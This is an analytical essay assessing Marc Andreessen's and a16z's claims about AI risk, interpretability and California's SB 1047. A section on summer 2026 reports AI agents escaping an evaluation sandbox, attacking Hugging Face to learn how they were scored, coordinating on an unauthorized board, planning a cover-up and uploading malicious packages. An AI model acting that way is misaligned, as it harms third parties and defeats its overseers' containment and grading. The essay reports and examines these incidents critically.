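He began by saying that chimpanzees might once have argued that there was no harm in humans becoming smarter than they were, and now they live in zoos. Why, he asked, should people feel safe about AI? Andreessen replied with a longer version of the essay's argument. He said that evolution works through conflict, so billions of years of it have wired living things to fight. People build machine intelligence as a tool, he said, jokingly calling this intelligent design, and "it has what we design into it".

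This is a decent reason to think that AI will lack one source of aggression. But humans have harmed chimpanzees mostly by cutting down forest to use the land for other things, not out of aggression. An AI system pursuing some large task could harm people in the same way, without any urge to conquer them.

Thompson next asked about accidents, in particular "the so-called paperclip problem". In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, someone tells an extremely capable AI to make paperclips, and it converts everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The story depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

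Andreessen thought that the paperclip story contradicted itself. He said it requires an AI clever enough to get around every security measure, manufacture its own chips and manipulate human beings, yet so stupid that it cares only about paperclips. But he was using "stupid" to mean "having a goal that seems pointless to us". Someone who devotes his whole life to winning at poker may be wasting it and still be an intelligent player. Andreessen's reply also fits badly with what he had said about chimpanzees, because if an AI system has only what its designers put into it, becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself give it wiser goals.

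Thompson made a similar point when he suggested that Andreessen had an orthogonality argument of his own, since Andreessen expected AI to be more intelligent than humans yet have no will or drive. Andreessen responded by comparing the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which did not address Thompson's point. He then turned to ethics, telling Thompson that doomers say a dangerous AI would be unable to reason morally and that "you can actually disprove that today" by having a moral argument with GPT, Bard or Bing.

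Andreessen's observation about chatbots was correct, and it counts against one picture of AI, the obsessive machine that can't understand why anyone would object to its plan. But it doesn't show that a system that can discuss ethics will behave ethically, since a person can write well about honesty and still commit fraud.

Thompson then defended Andreessen's conclusion better than Andreessen had, by proposing a mechanism. In his view, human drives and emotions come from the older parts of the brain, while AI resembles the neocortex, the newer part that gives people their intelligence. Engineers may therefore be able to build intelligence without the drives. But this argument works only if intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is the orthogonality thesis. Anyone who makes it accepts the premise of the paperclip story and has to rely on developers to choose the goals well.

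### Asking Andreessen for a hypothesis

In the essay, Andreessen had asked what testable hypothesis his opponents could offer. Thompson likewise asked him to name a claim that, if shown to be true, would change his view.

Andreessen pointed to the systems of the day and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Thompson mentioned his strange encounter with Sydney, the persona that had emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February. Andreessen laughed and described a cartoon in which a monster from outer space can't understand why a human isn't afraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email. He then said that engineers build things, test them, find the risks and work out how to contain them, as people have done with every technology.

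Andreessen had written that AI will *never* kill humanity. No AI had declared itself emperor by June 2023, but the good behavior of the 2023 models is weak evidence about systems that he expected to be far more powerful.

Thompson later asked again whether anything could change Andreessen's mind, and this time Andreessen gave some conditions. He would reconsider if an AI system began doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip plants or developing its own fusion generator. He found it funny to imagine a hostile "baby" AI in a laboratory near San Francisco that couldn't take over the world because Nvidia had run out of chips. Thompson asked whether he meant that people could then pull the plug. Instead of answering, Andreessen said that people should be alarmed if he died mysteriously and a money trail showed that an AI had hired the hitman.

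These conditions still improve on the essay, which contains none, and most of them describe observable behavior. But the evidence would come late. Nobody can unplug an AI that has its own power station, and the hitman test would be met only after Andreessen was dead.

### Humility and the upside

Thompson also asked whether the warning about nuclear physicists applied to Andreessen. People might be grateful for Netscape, he said, and still wonder why its founder was commenting on the future of society. Andreessen agreed that he might be wrong and said he was one voice among many. He then borrowed the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between people with an "unconstrained vision", who expect sweeping transformations of society, and people with a "constrained vision", who think the world is complicated and want to proceed a step at a time. Andreessen put himself in the constrained group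 and the doomers in the unconstrained one, along with communists and Nazis.

Thompson replied that Andreessen sounded unconstrained about the benefits. This was fair, because Andreessen had said earlier in the conversation that AI could be the most important technological advance since fire. Andreessen answered that he expected the benefits to arrive gradually, and he recommended the title of the economist Brad DeLong's book, *Slouching Towards Utopia*. Thompson accepted this and agreed that one could see a clear path from existing systems to the personal AI tutor.

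But the tutor is the easiest case. In the essay, Andreessen also expects people to cure all diseases and reach the stars, and he calls AI development a moral obligation. These claims sound more ambitious than slouching. Someone who doubts that anybody can predict a technology's effects has no grounds for certainty that it will never kill us either.

He was more candid about ordinary harms. When his team launched the web browser, he said, people warned him about hacking and stolen credit card numbers, and "That all happened." He still thinks the internet has been a gigantic advance, and most people would probably agree. But those warnings correctly predicted harm, and Alan Jacobs had asked about such predictions when Andreessen recommended the Pessimists Archive.

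Thompson's last challenge on AI was about China. He asked whether wanting to beat China conflicted with wanting American companies to give their models away, and said the passage on China had looked to him like something that would appeal to Washington. Andreessen saw no conflict because he assumes Chinese spies have penetrated all the labs and get "basically nightly updates", so keeping a model closed protects very little. He offered no evidence about any particular lab.

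If he is right, publishing the models harms the United States less than it seems to. But a lead that a rival can copy overnight is also hardly worth racing for. And if foreign agents take copies every night, the companies do not control their systems as fully as the essay requires.

### Patel, blocking and friendlier formats

Thompson asked Andreessen, "Why do you block people who disagree?" Andreessen had once blocked Thompson, then unblocked him after Thompson sent an email. Andreessen replied that he followed about 22,000 people on Twitter and handled the volume by following or blocking people based on a single tweet. He said he was trying to expose himself to new ideas, treated the site as a video game, and would unblock anyone who asked once.

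Andreessen also reportedly blocked Dwarkesh Patel after Patel criticized him. If the cause was *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, which Patel published on 13 June 2023 in answer to Andreessen's earlier essay, the block followed from that essay. One version of the story links the block to the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", but the manifesto did not exist until October.

The block looks worse because Andreessen knew Patel was a serious interviewer. Four months before the critique, in the podcast episode *Marc Andreessen*, Patel had asked him whether NFTs (digital ownership tokens) are useless and what a16z's biggest vulnerabilities are. But blocking someone on Twitter is not very significant, since nobody is obliged to read a critic's tweets and Andreessen could still have answered Patel in an essay.

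The more important objection is that developers don't fully control what they build, and Andreessen answered it only in part, by describing building, testing and containing on Stratechery. Thompson came closer than Andreessen to answering the Chernobyl example. He argued that nuclear power has an excellent safety record even including the Soviet disasters, because coal and other sources of pollution do so much more damage, and Andreessen agreed. That is a good argument against banning nuclear power, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that the engineers at Chernobyl lost control of a machine they had designed.

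The remaining interviews were easier on him. In Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, he discussed the essay with a partner at his own firm. That October he and Horowitz, the firm's other founder, answered listeners' questions about the manifesto, but listeners could not follow up. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2024 for Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) and asked about the best and worst parts of President Biden's AI directive, but in a rapid-fire format at a16z's own summit. Politicians and chief executives also prefer friendly interviewers, so the pattern isn't damning, but it does mean that most of his useful replies to criticism come from June 2023.

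### Changing his mind about Covid

The Stratechery interview contains one clear example of Andreessen revising something he had published. In April 2020 he wrote "It's Time to Build", which attacked Western institutions for failing to prepare for the pandemic. He told Thompson he wrote it in anger after New York hospitals ran short of protective clothing and asked the public for rain ponchos. Three years later he said the virus was airborne and the gowns and masks had probably done nothing. He said he kicked himself a little, because he had once sat on a hospital board and seen how hospitals handle airborne diseases, but he excused himself because the science wasn't clear at the time.

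His new view is contested, since many researchers think that well-fitted masks do protect people. He kept the essay's conclusion, that America should build more, and dropped only the example. Even so, he volunteered that the facts behind a famous essay had changed, after Thompson admitted that one of his own Covid articles had aged badly. The admission was probably easier for him because the mistake embarrassed nobody he worked with.

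In an interview, Andreessen said that the way to ruin a venture firm is to give up on a technology too early, and that "you can't flinch". He asked how founders must feel when their own investors announce that the technology they are still working on is over. He said plenty of other people can draw negative conclusions in public. He was talking about commercial prospects, not safety, and loyalty to founders is admirable in an investor. But the same loyalty would make it awkward for him to announce that he had underestimated a danger in a technology his firm was funding.

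Andreessen also left a smaller error uncorrected. He told Thompson that he had recently looked up the precautionary principle and that the German Greens had invented it in the 1970s to oppose nuclear power. The German Green party dates from 1980, although the movements that formed it are older, and histories of the principle usually begin with West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, particularly on air pollution. Nuclear power became part of the argument later. Thompson didn't question the claim, and in October Andreessen repeated in the manifesto that the principle was invented to stop nuclear power. His case against the principle doesn't depend on who invented it, so he could have corrected the error without weakening his argument.

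### How a16z reissued the podcasts

On 1 January 2026, a16z reposted the manifesto episode with Horowitz and Andreessen under the heading "Perennial". The episode notes contain no correction. They describe the manifesto as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative" and direct listeners to the full text. The page's legal footer includes the sentence "All content speaks only as of the date indicated", but the page has two dates, and it is unclear which one applies.

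The firm also reissued the June 2023 conversation with Casado, and this time it changed the notes. In the original notes, a16z wrote that Andreessen wanted to dispel fears about AI's risks, "both real and imagined". It dropped that phrase from the notes for the reissue, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which describe Andreessen as "arguing that AI does not threaten our humanity" and fears of existential catastrophe as "misplaced". Both versions end by predicting only that AI *may* save the world, or help to save it, which is a more modest claim than the title.

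The one revision a16z made to the podcast notes removed a concession. The older wording was more accurate, because Andreessen accepts in the essay that criminals and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, so he did think some of the risks were real. Whoever rewrote the notes may simply have wanted a cleaner summary, and a podcast blurb is weak evidence.

### Jobs and the pace of change

Andreessen put his case a little differently in 2026, in an interview that first appeared on the Latent Space podcast and that a16z posted in April. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks that AI utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because eight billion people make the world messy. This argument about speed is compatible with the category-error argument but doesn't depend on it, since somebody could believe that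 AI systems have dangerous goals and still expect everything to take longer than the doomers think.

Andreessen's argument that adoption will be slow is the better of the two because people can check it. If companies and governments adopt AI slowly even as the systems improve, he will look right. But slow adoption would not protect anyone from a system that causes harm during testing, before anybody has adopted it.

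Joe Rogan interviewed Andreessen in May. According to the summary accompanying Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he argues that AI is less a replacement technology than a "universal layer of cognitive augmentation", and that its long-term effects will be overwhelmingly positive despite public fear about automation. That sounds like the essay's position on jobs, but the two claims lead to different predictions.

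Under the essay's argument, old jobs can disappear as long as new ones replace them. If every translator lost their job and found a better one, the essay would be right. The augmentation claim is narrower. It implies that AI mostly helps people do the jobs they have, so the translators' job losses would count against it.

If employers hired fewer junior programmers because AI agents did the routine coding, while total employment held steady, that would somewhat weaken the augmentation claim, at least for programming. The essay's claim would still stand, because the programmers might find work elsewhere. If total employment fell for two years, Andreessen could still say that new demand takes time to appear. He would also be right that other factors, such as high interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic, can reduce hiring in the same occupations, so a fall in hiring would prove little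 until somebody had ruled them out.

A lasting fall in employment or wages across the whole economy would count against the essay if it followed the spread of AI and other causes couldn't explain it. Data on one occupation or age group can't settle whether this has happened, but they can show that the change is painful for particular people, which the essay barely discusses.

### The incidents of summer 2026

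The claim that people control AI got a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), those agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them.

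OpenAI brought in independent researchers, including METR, which tests AI systems. In its August 2026 report on the agents' behavior, METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand the scoring, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

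Other cases followed. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counted four intrusions into other companies by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered the case said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI said the agents' actions were "benign".

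Andreessen had said AI has what people design into it. Nobody at OpenAI designed the message board, and for about a week the company did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI had control in that it could stop the agents once it found out, but they were not doing only what it intended. Patel pointed to this difference in 2023.

Whether the agents had goals depends on what the word means, as it did for the chess program. The Nation's columnist wrote that agents can't actually feel excitement but can certainly act as though they do. Andreessen could accept that. It is harder for him to accept that the agents acted for three days as though they wanted something, and that the victim was a company with no part in the test. The agents didn't need anything like a survival drive to do this. Most likely, their training had rewarded them for scoring well, and learning how the scorer worked was a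 way to score well. If so, they caused harm by following their instructions far too competently, a possibility the essay leaves out.

People disagree about how alarming this is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote that the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, though this is an impression and it is unclear what half of a takeover would be. Kapoor and Narayanan say the safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment failure that will get harder to fix as agents learn to reason covertly. The rival view is that they were a security failure. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists repeated an industry story about how powerful its products are.

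Higgins's reading is the best one available to Andreessen's defenders. It resembles the essay's complaint that developers who express fear are boasting, and it suggests that better containment would solve the problem. The incidents also fell far short of killing anyone. But Higgins concedes that one of the world's richest AI companies failed to confine its own system during a test. Andreessen proposes building things, testing them and containing the risks as they appear, which works only if the tests themselves are contained.

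Under the conditions he gave Thompson, Andreessen does not have to change his mind yet, because no AI has built a chip plant or hired a hitman. His first condition, that AI should do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", comes closest to being met. The agents planned a cover-up on their message boards, according to The Nation, and most people would call that devious. But Andreessen can reply that the agents did not decide anything, because in his view code can't. His theory makes that condition impossible to meet, so only the behavioral conditions are worth holding him to.

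Andreessen's statements should also be judged by what had happened when he made them. When he asked in June 2023 whether AI systems were seizing control of their computers, the answer was no, so he made no factual error. The summary of his June 2026 appearance on a16z's show presents technological progress as one of humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems, but it came before the break-in, as did his remarks in April and May. None of them can count as a refusal to face it.

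The essay is still on the firm's website, however, and its claim that people control AI now needs a qualification. Andreessen could add one without giving up much, by writing that people own AI and can usually switch it off, that they don't always know what it is doing, and that he still sees no sign that it will kill anyone. Many of his critics would disagree only with the last part.

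## Were a16z's statements about the "black box" and the Biden meetings corrected?

Andreessen's essay and manifesto are mostly forecasts and value judgements, so they contain little that his critics could ask him to correct. In late 2023 his firm, a16z, made a claim that was easier to check when it told the US president and a House of Lords committee that AI developers had solved the "black box" problem. The claim was false, and two of its signatories have since admitted this.

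### One sentence for three audiences

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani listed six categories of policy that could affect open models and found five of them in the order. They called the order good news on paper but warned that "the devil is in the details". It gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to consult experts and recommend what to do about open models, according to Fortune (2024). The government was therefore still deciding its policy on open models when a16z wrote to the president.

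a16z posted its open letter to Biden on X on 3 November. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, and so did Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. In the sentence that caused the trouble, a16z noted that advocates of AI safety guidelines "often allude to the 'black box' nature of AI models", meaning that the logic behind a model's conclusions isn't transparent. It went on: "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". According to the letter, this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". a16z did not name the advancements.

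The firm used the same sentence in its written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Martin Casado, the a16z partner, made the claim a third time on 6 December 2023, at a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

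a16z seems to have adapted one text for different readers. Whole passages in the surviving extracts of Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* match Casado's statement almost word for word, with "the U.K." in place of "America". Somebody missed one, and the Lords committee received a passage that begins "It's not hyperbole to assert that America's AI leadership is crucial".

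### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado put the sentence at the end of a paragraph on why open source is safer. He first argues that when programmers publish the code of ordinary software, thousands of strangers can read it, and somebody will probably notice a flaw that the original team missed. He compares this to peer review and says it makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

But people can't read an open-weight model the way they read code. Its parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them how the model will behave. The comparison with peer review works only if people can read the numbers, and Casado answered that objection by declaring the problem solved, so the error is more serious than a slip in a background paragraph.

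Casado could have written that open models help people to study the black box, which would have been true and would still have supported his conclusion. Outsiders can run an open model, test it, change it and publish what they find, and much interpretability research depends on having the parameters. His other arguments, that a few large companies might dominate AI, that universities need models they can afford, and that America might lose its lead to China, don't depend on the black-box claim.

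Casado opened the same statement by complaining that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data", but he gave none for his own claim about the black box.

### Why researchers called it false

The fullest account of the episode is *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. They compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could explain what each number inside it meant because they had put it there for a reason, but nobody can do that for a large language model, whose numbers come from training.

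Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, responded to a16z directly: "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." He also ruled out that it was a reasonable misinterpretation. In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar admissions in 2024 and 2025. If the problem was still open in those years, nobody had solved it by November 2023.

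I don't think motive explains the response. An interpretability researcher has some interest in the problem staying unsolved, since his salary depends on it, but he has a much bigger interest in being known as the person who solved it.

The most charitable guess is that a16z had heard about a real advance and exaggerated it. In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic published a way to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of pieces that people could label more easily. But they tried it only on a tiny, single-layer model and did not claim to have solved the black box problem.

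A demonstration from late 2024 gives a better idea of the pace. Transluce, an independent research lab, recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and trained a second AI to summarize the results in English. The researchers then asked the Llama model which was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. It answered 9.11, a mistake that many models made at the time.

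When the researchers examined which positions were active as the model produced the word "bigger", they found ones associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. Those associations would explain why the model called 9.11 bigger than 9.9, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or a Bible verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. A year after a16z had told the president that the problem was solved, researchers considered diagnosing one wrong answer an achievement.

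The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that developers still couldn't read a model's reasoning as they read code. Although the question was urgent and METR had the agents' own messages, it reported only what seemed to have been their main motive. METR isn't an interpretability lab and its investigation was brief, so specialists with more time might have learned more.

### Who took it back, and where

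Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when people pressed him, that the claim wasn't true. Lovely collected both admissions in a post on X in June 2024, seven months after the letter.

Carmack's answer is candid, and many people sign open letters because they agree with the general point. But signatures are meant to show that knowledgeable people vouch for a letter's contents. Biden's staff could reasonably have assumed that a famous programmer had read a technical claim before signing. Carmack also runs a startup that aims to build artificial general intelligence, so he was well able to judge the claim once he looked at it.

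LeCun's signature probably carried more weight because he is one of the inventors of modern neural networks. He certainly knew the state of interpretability research, which nobody would expect of Cowen. Yudkowsky and Soares report no concession from either of them.

Casado's concession matters most, since he had made the claim to the Senate in his own name. He deserves some credit for not arguing about the meaning of "solved", as people in his position usually do. But correcting an error means fixing it where it was made, and Schumer's office lists his statement in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* without any note of a correction. A Senate aide who reads it there will see the claim that industry has solved the black-box problem, with no indication that Casado retracted it on X.

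The same goes for the evidence in London, which a letter to the committee could have corrected. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by a16z or any signatory to contact either government to correct the record. The claim comes from people who dislike a16z's politics, and they could have missed a private letter. But if a16z sent one, it could easily refute the claim by publishing it.

The rest of their account matches the documents fairly well. Casado's statement contains the claim they attribute to him, though he used "solved" and the firm used "resolved". They call the letter to Biden a "briefing", which makes a post on X sound more official than it was. They also write that researchers at the top labs came out against the claim, but Nanda is the only one they quote responding to it, and Gao's remark was about the field in general. None of this affects the main point, which Casado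 and Carmack accept.

### Did lawmakers rely on it?

The Lords committee treated the black-box problem as unsolved. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2 February 2024), describes models as black boxes in at least four places. Early on, it says that it isn't always possible to trace how a model gets from an input to an output, "though efforts are underway" to improve this. It lists the problem among the reasons for caution about using models in high-stakes settings. It warns that if a model connected to the water or electricity supply failed, engineers might struggle to fix it because of its "black-box nature". Later it calls large language models "very complex and poorly understood".

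The committee had looked at a16z's evidence, because it cited the firm on several other subjects, including regulatory capture, the cost of computing for universities and the risks of a market dominated by closed models, and quoted its warning about a "government-protected cartel". In those passages it neither repeats the black-box claim nor comments on it. The committee had more than 900 pages of written evidence and an Oxford professor of computer science, Michael Wooldridge, as its adviser, so it was well placed to disregard a bad claim.

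a16z did rather well out of the report anyway. The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", asked the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective, and thought a complete ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. But it did not accept that open models were safe. It saw a "credible security risk" in the uncontrolled spread of very capable ones, and it asked the UK's AI Safety Institute to review how far it was safe to publish their weights. That was the one question on which a solved black box would have helped the firm.

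Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, on a motion by the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, to take note of it. The report contradicted a16z, and Casado and Carmack had conceded the point at least five months before the debate. The debate would have been a natural occasion for the firm to correct its evidence.

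The public can't know whether anyone corrected the claim at the Senate forum, because the forums took place behind closed doors, without the transcript a committee hearing would have left. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had set them up because he thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and OpenAI's Aleksander Madry were at the same forum as Casado, and any of them could have told the senators that the claim was wrong.

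Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, did say that competition in the open-source community "could be a powerful tool" for improving safety if the leading developers took a "more modular" approach. That condition suggests he did not believe the main safety problem with open models had gone away.

The false claim seems to have done little damage, at least in Britain, which partly excuses a16z for not correcting it. But the firm could not have known that the committee would be so well advised, and a correction would have taken one email.

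### What Biden officials are supposed to have said

In December 2024, Andreessen said on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that Biden officials had told him, in meetings in Washington that May, not to fund AI startups. He said they told him AI would belong to two or three large companies that the government would control and protect from competition. When he objected that AI is mathematics that universities teach everywhere, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. The next month, he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he and Horowitz had met senior White House staff, and that the plan covered the rest of Biden's presidency and a second term.

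If officials did say this, it was a scandal, and it would largely vindicate Andreessen's argument about Baptists and Bootleggers. He was at the meetings, which gives his account some weight. He and Horowitz endorsed Trump that July, which is consistent with the meetings having alarmed them, though they also gave other reasons, such as cryptocurrency policy and a proposed tax on unrealized gains.

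Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contradicted Andreessen's account. OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the two or three companies, so Altman was in a good position to know about such a plan but probably would not have wanted to confirm it. He can also speak only about his own dealings with the administration, and an official might have said something foolish to Andreessen without ever mentioning it to Altman.

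The administration's public position also counts against the story. On 30 July 2024, about two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department published the report on open models that Biden had ordered. It found no need at the time to restrict companies from making the key components of powerful AI systems widely available. Alan Davidson, the assistant secretary responsible, told the Associated Press, "We recognize the importance of open systems", as Fortune reported. A government that meant to confine AI to two or three firms would have had good reason to restrict open models, since startups build on them.

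That is the nearest thing to a denial in the official documents, but it is not conclusive. The finding applied only to the present, officials sometimes say one thing in a report and another in a meeting, and parts of an administration may disagree with each other.

### A plan or a prediction?

It is possible that neither side is lying. Many people in 2024 expected that only a few companies would be able to afford the most advanced models. The Lords committee cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years, and it considered it plausible that a few of the largest models would power many smaller ones. The committee did not want this to happen and recommended more competition.

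An official making the same prediction to Andreessen might have said that two or three big companies would dominate AI, that the government would have to work closely with them, and that startups should not expect to compete at the frontier. An investor in startups could easily hear this as a threat, and a careless official might have phrased it as one.

Andreessen and Horowitz were also primed to hear it that way. Months before the meetings, Horowitz had told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's executive order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". This suggests that the partners went to Washington already believing that the administration favored the incumbents. It doesn't show that they were wrong, and it doesn't explain why, in their account, officials who were only forecasting the cost of computer chips would have brought up classified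 physics.

In August 2025, people were still trying to work out what Marc Andreessen had heard. That month, the newsletter *AI #129* ran an item headed "Andreessen Mystery Potentially Solved", introduced with "What did Marc hear? Probably this?"

### Why the second case stays open

The black-box claim was about the state of a scientific field. Its wording was public, researchers in the field could compare it with what they knew, and eventually even people who had signed it agreed that it was wrong. Andreessen's claim about the meetings can also be checked in principle, but the evidence would have to come from the people who were there or from notes they made at the time. No recording or transcript has appeared. Andreessen named no officials when he first told the story, which makes it difficult for any particular person to deny it.

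Later events can't settle it either, because Biden left office in January 2025 and nobody will see whether his administration would have carried out such a plan in a second term.

Listing this as an error that Andreessen has failed to correct would therefore be unfair, because nobody has established an error. It is fair to ask him who spoke, in what meeting and in roughly what words, and whether he or Horowitz wrote anything down afterwards. An email to a colleague from that week, describing the conversation before it had any political use, would be far better evidence than an interview given after the election. Former officials who remember the conversation differently could give the same details.

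David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had appointed as his AI adviser, repeated the claim in March 2026. His position makes the story sound more like an established fact. But Sacks did not work for Biden, and unless he attended the meetings or has seen a record of them, his version rests entirely on Andreessen's. He was, however, better placed than almost anyone to ask what records exist.

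## Which industry claims about California's SB 1047 were inaccurate?

Anyone can check opponents' claims about SB 1047 against its text, because the legislature published a new version each time the bill changed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, from the one Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 to the final text of 3 September.

### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and more than $100 million to train.

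The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

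The developer of a covered model had several duties:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities.
- Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
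- It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
- After release, it had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Under the bill, companies would write their own protocols and would not need a license to train a model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

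### How the text changed

The table shows the terms that opponents and supporters argued about. "Fine-tuning" means training an existing model further to change its behavior, and the fine-tuning column gives the point at which whoever fine-tuned a model took on their own duties.

| Text printed | Computing power | Cost | Fine-tuning threshold | Standard of care | Shutdown duty | Certificate under penalty of perjury |
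|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | No minimum | None | For an exemption, "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Copies in the control of "a person" | Yes |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | Over 25% of the original model's computing power | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty | Copies in the control of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator | Yes |
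| 20 June and 3 July | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | 3×10^25 FLOP, no minimum cost | "Reasonable assurance" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Yes |
| 22 August and 3 September | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | "Reasonable care" | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | No |

The Senate passed the 16 May text, and the 5 June version was the first to include the $100 million minimum. The fine-tuning figure of 3×10^25 comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the amendments printed on 20 June. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million tests in the 3 July text, and another firm, Foley & Lardner (2024), gave the same 3×10^25 figure for that text. The legislature printed no new version until 19 August, so the 3 July text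 was current when a16z answered Wiener on 2 August. The legislature had adopted the final wording on all of these points by 22 August.

The phrase "or similar performance" in the May text covered any model that could be expected to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Training methods improve, so a company might have reached that level a few years later with far less computing power. Until lawmakers deleted the phrase on 5 June, it gave opponents a second reason, besides falling computing costs, to warn that the bill would eventually reach small companies.

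### Could developers go to jail for failing to foresee misuse?

Y Combinator claimed in a letter opposing SB 1047, sent before 1 July 2024, that the bill's perjury clause could send people who build AI to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The clause required a company officer to sign a certificate for the state, under penalty of perjury. The officer had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

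Y Combinator's claim was false. Brookings explained that a perjury conviction in California requires proof that a person willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. An officer who fails to anticipate a misuse doesn't know about it, so they can't lie about it. Wiener made the same point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." The bill's 5 June text also included some protection for honest mistakes. A developer who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith counted as compliant if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they met the bill's other duties.

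a16z was more careful. It had said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability" on model developers. Wiener called this misleading, but as a description of the clause it was accurate. The legislature's own summary of the bill said that it expanded the crime of perjury, and Wiener agreed that people who intentionally lied to the state could face charges.

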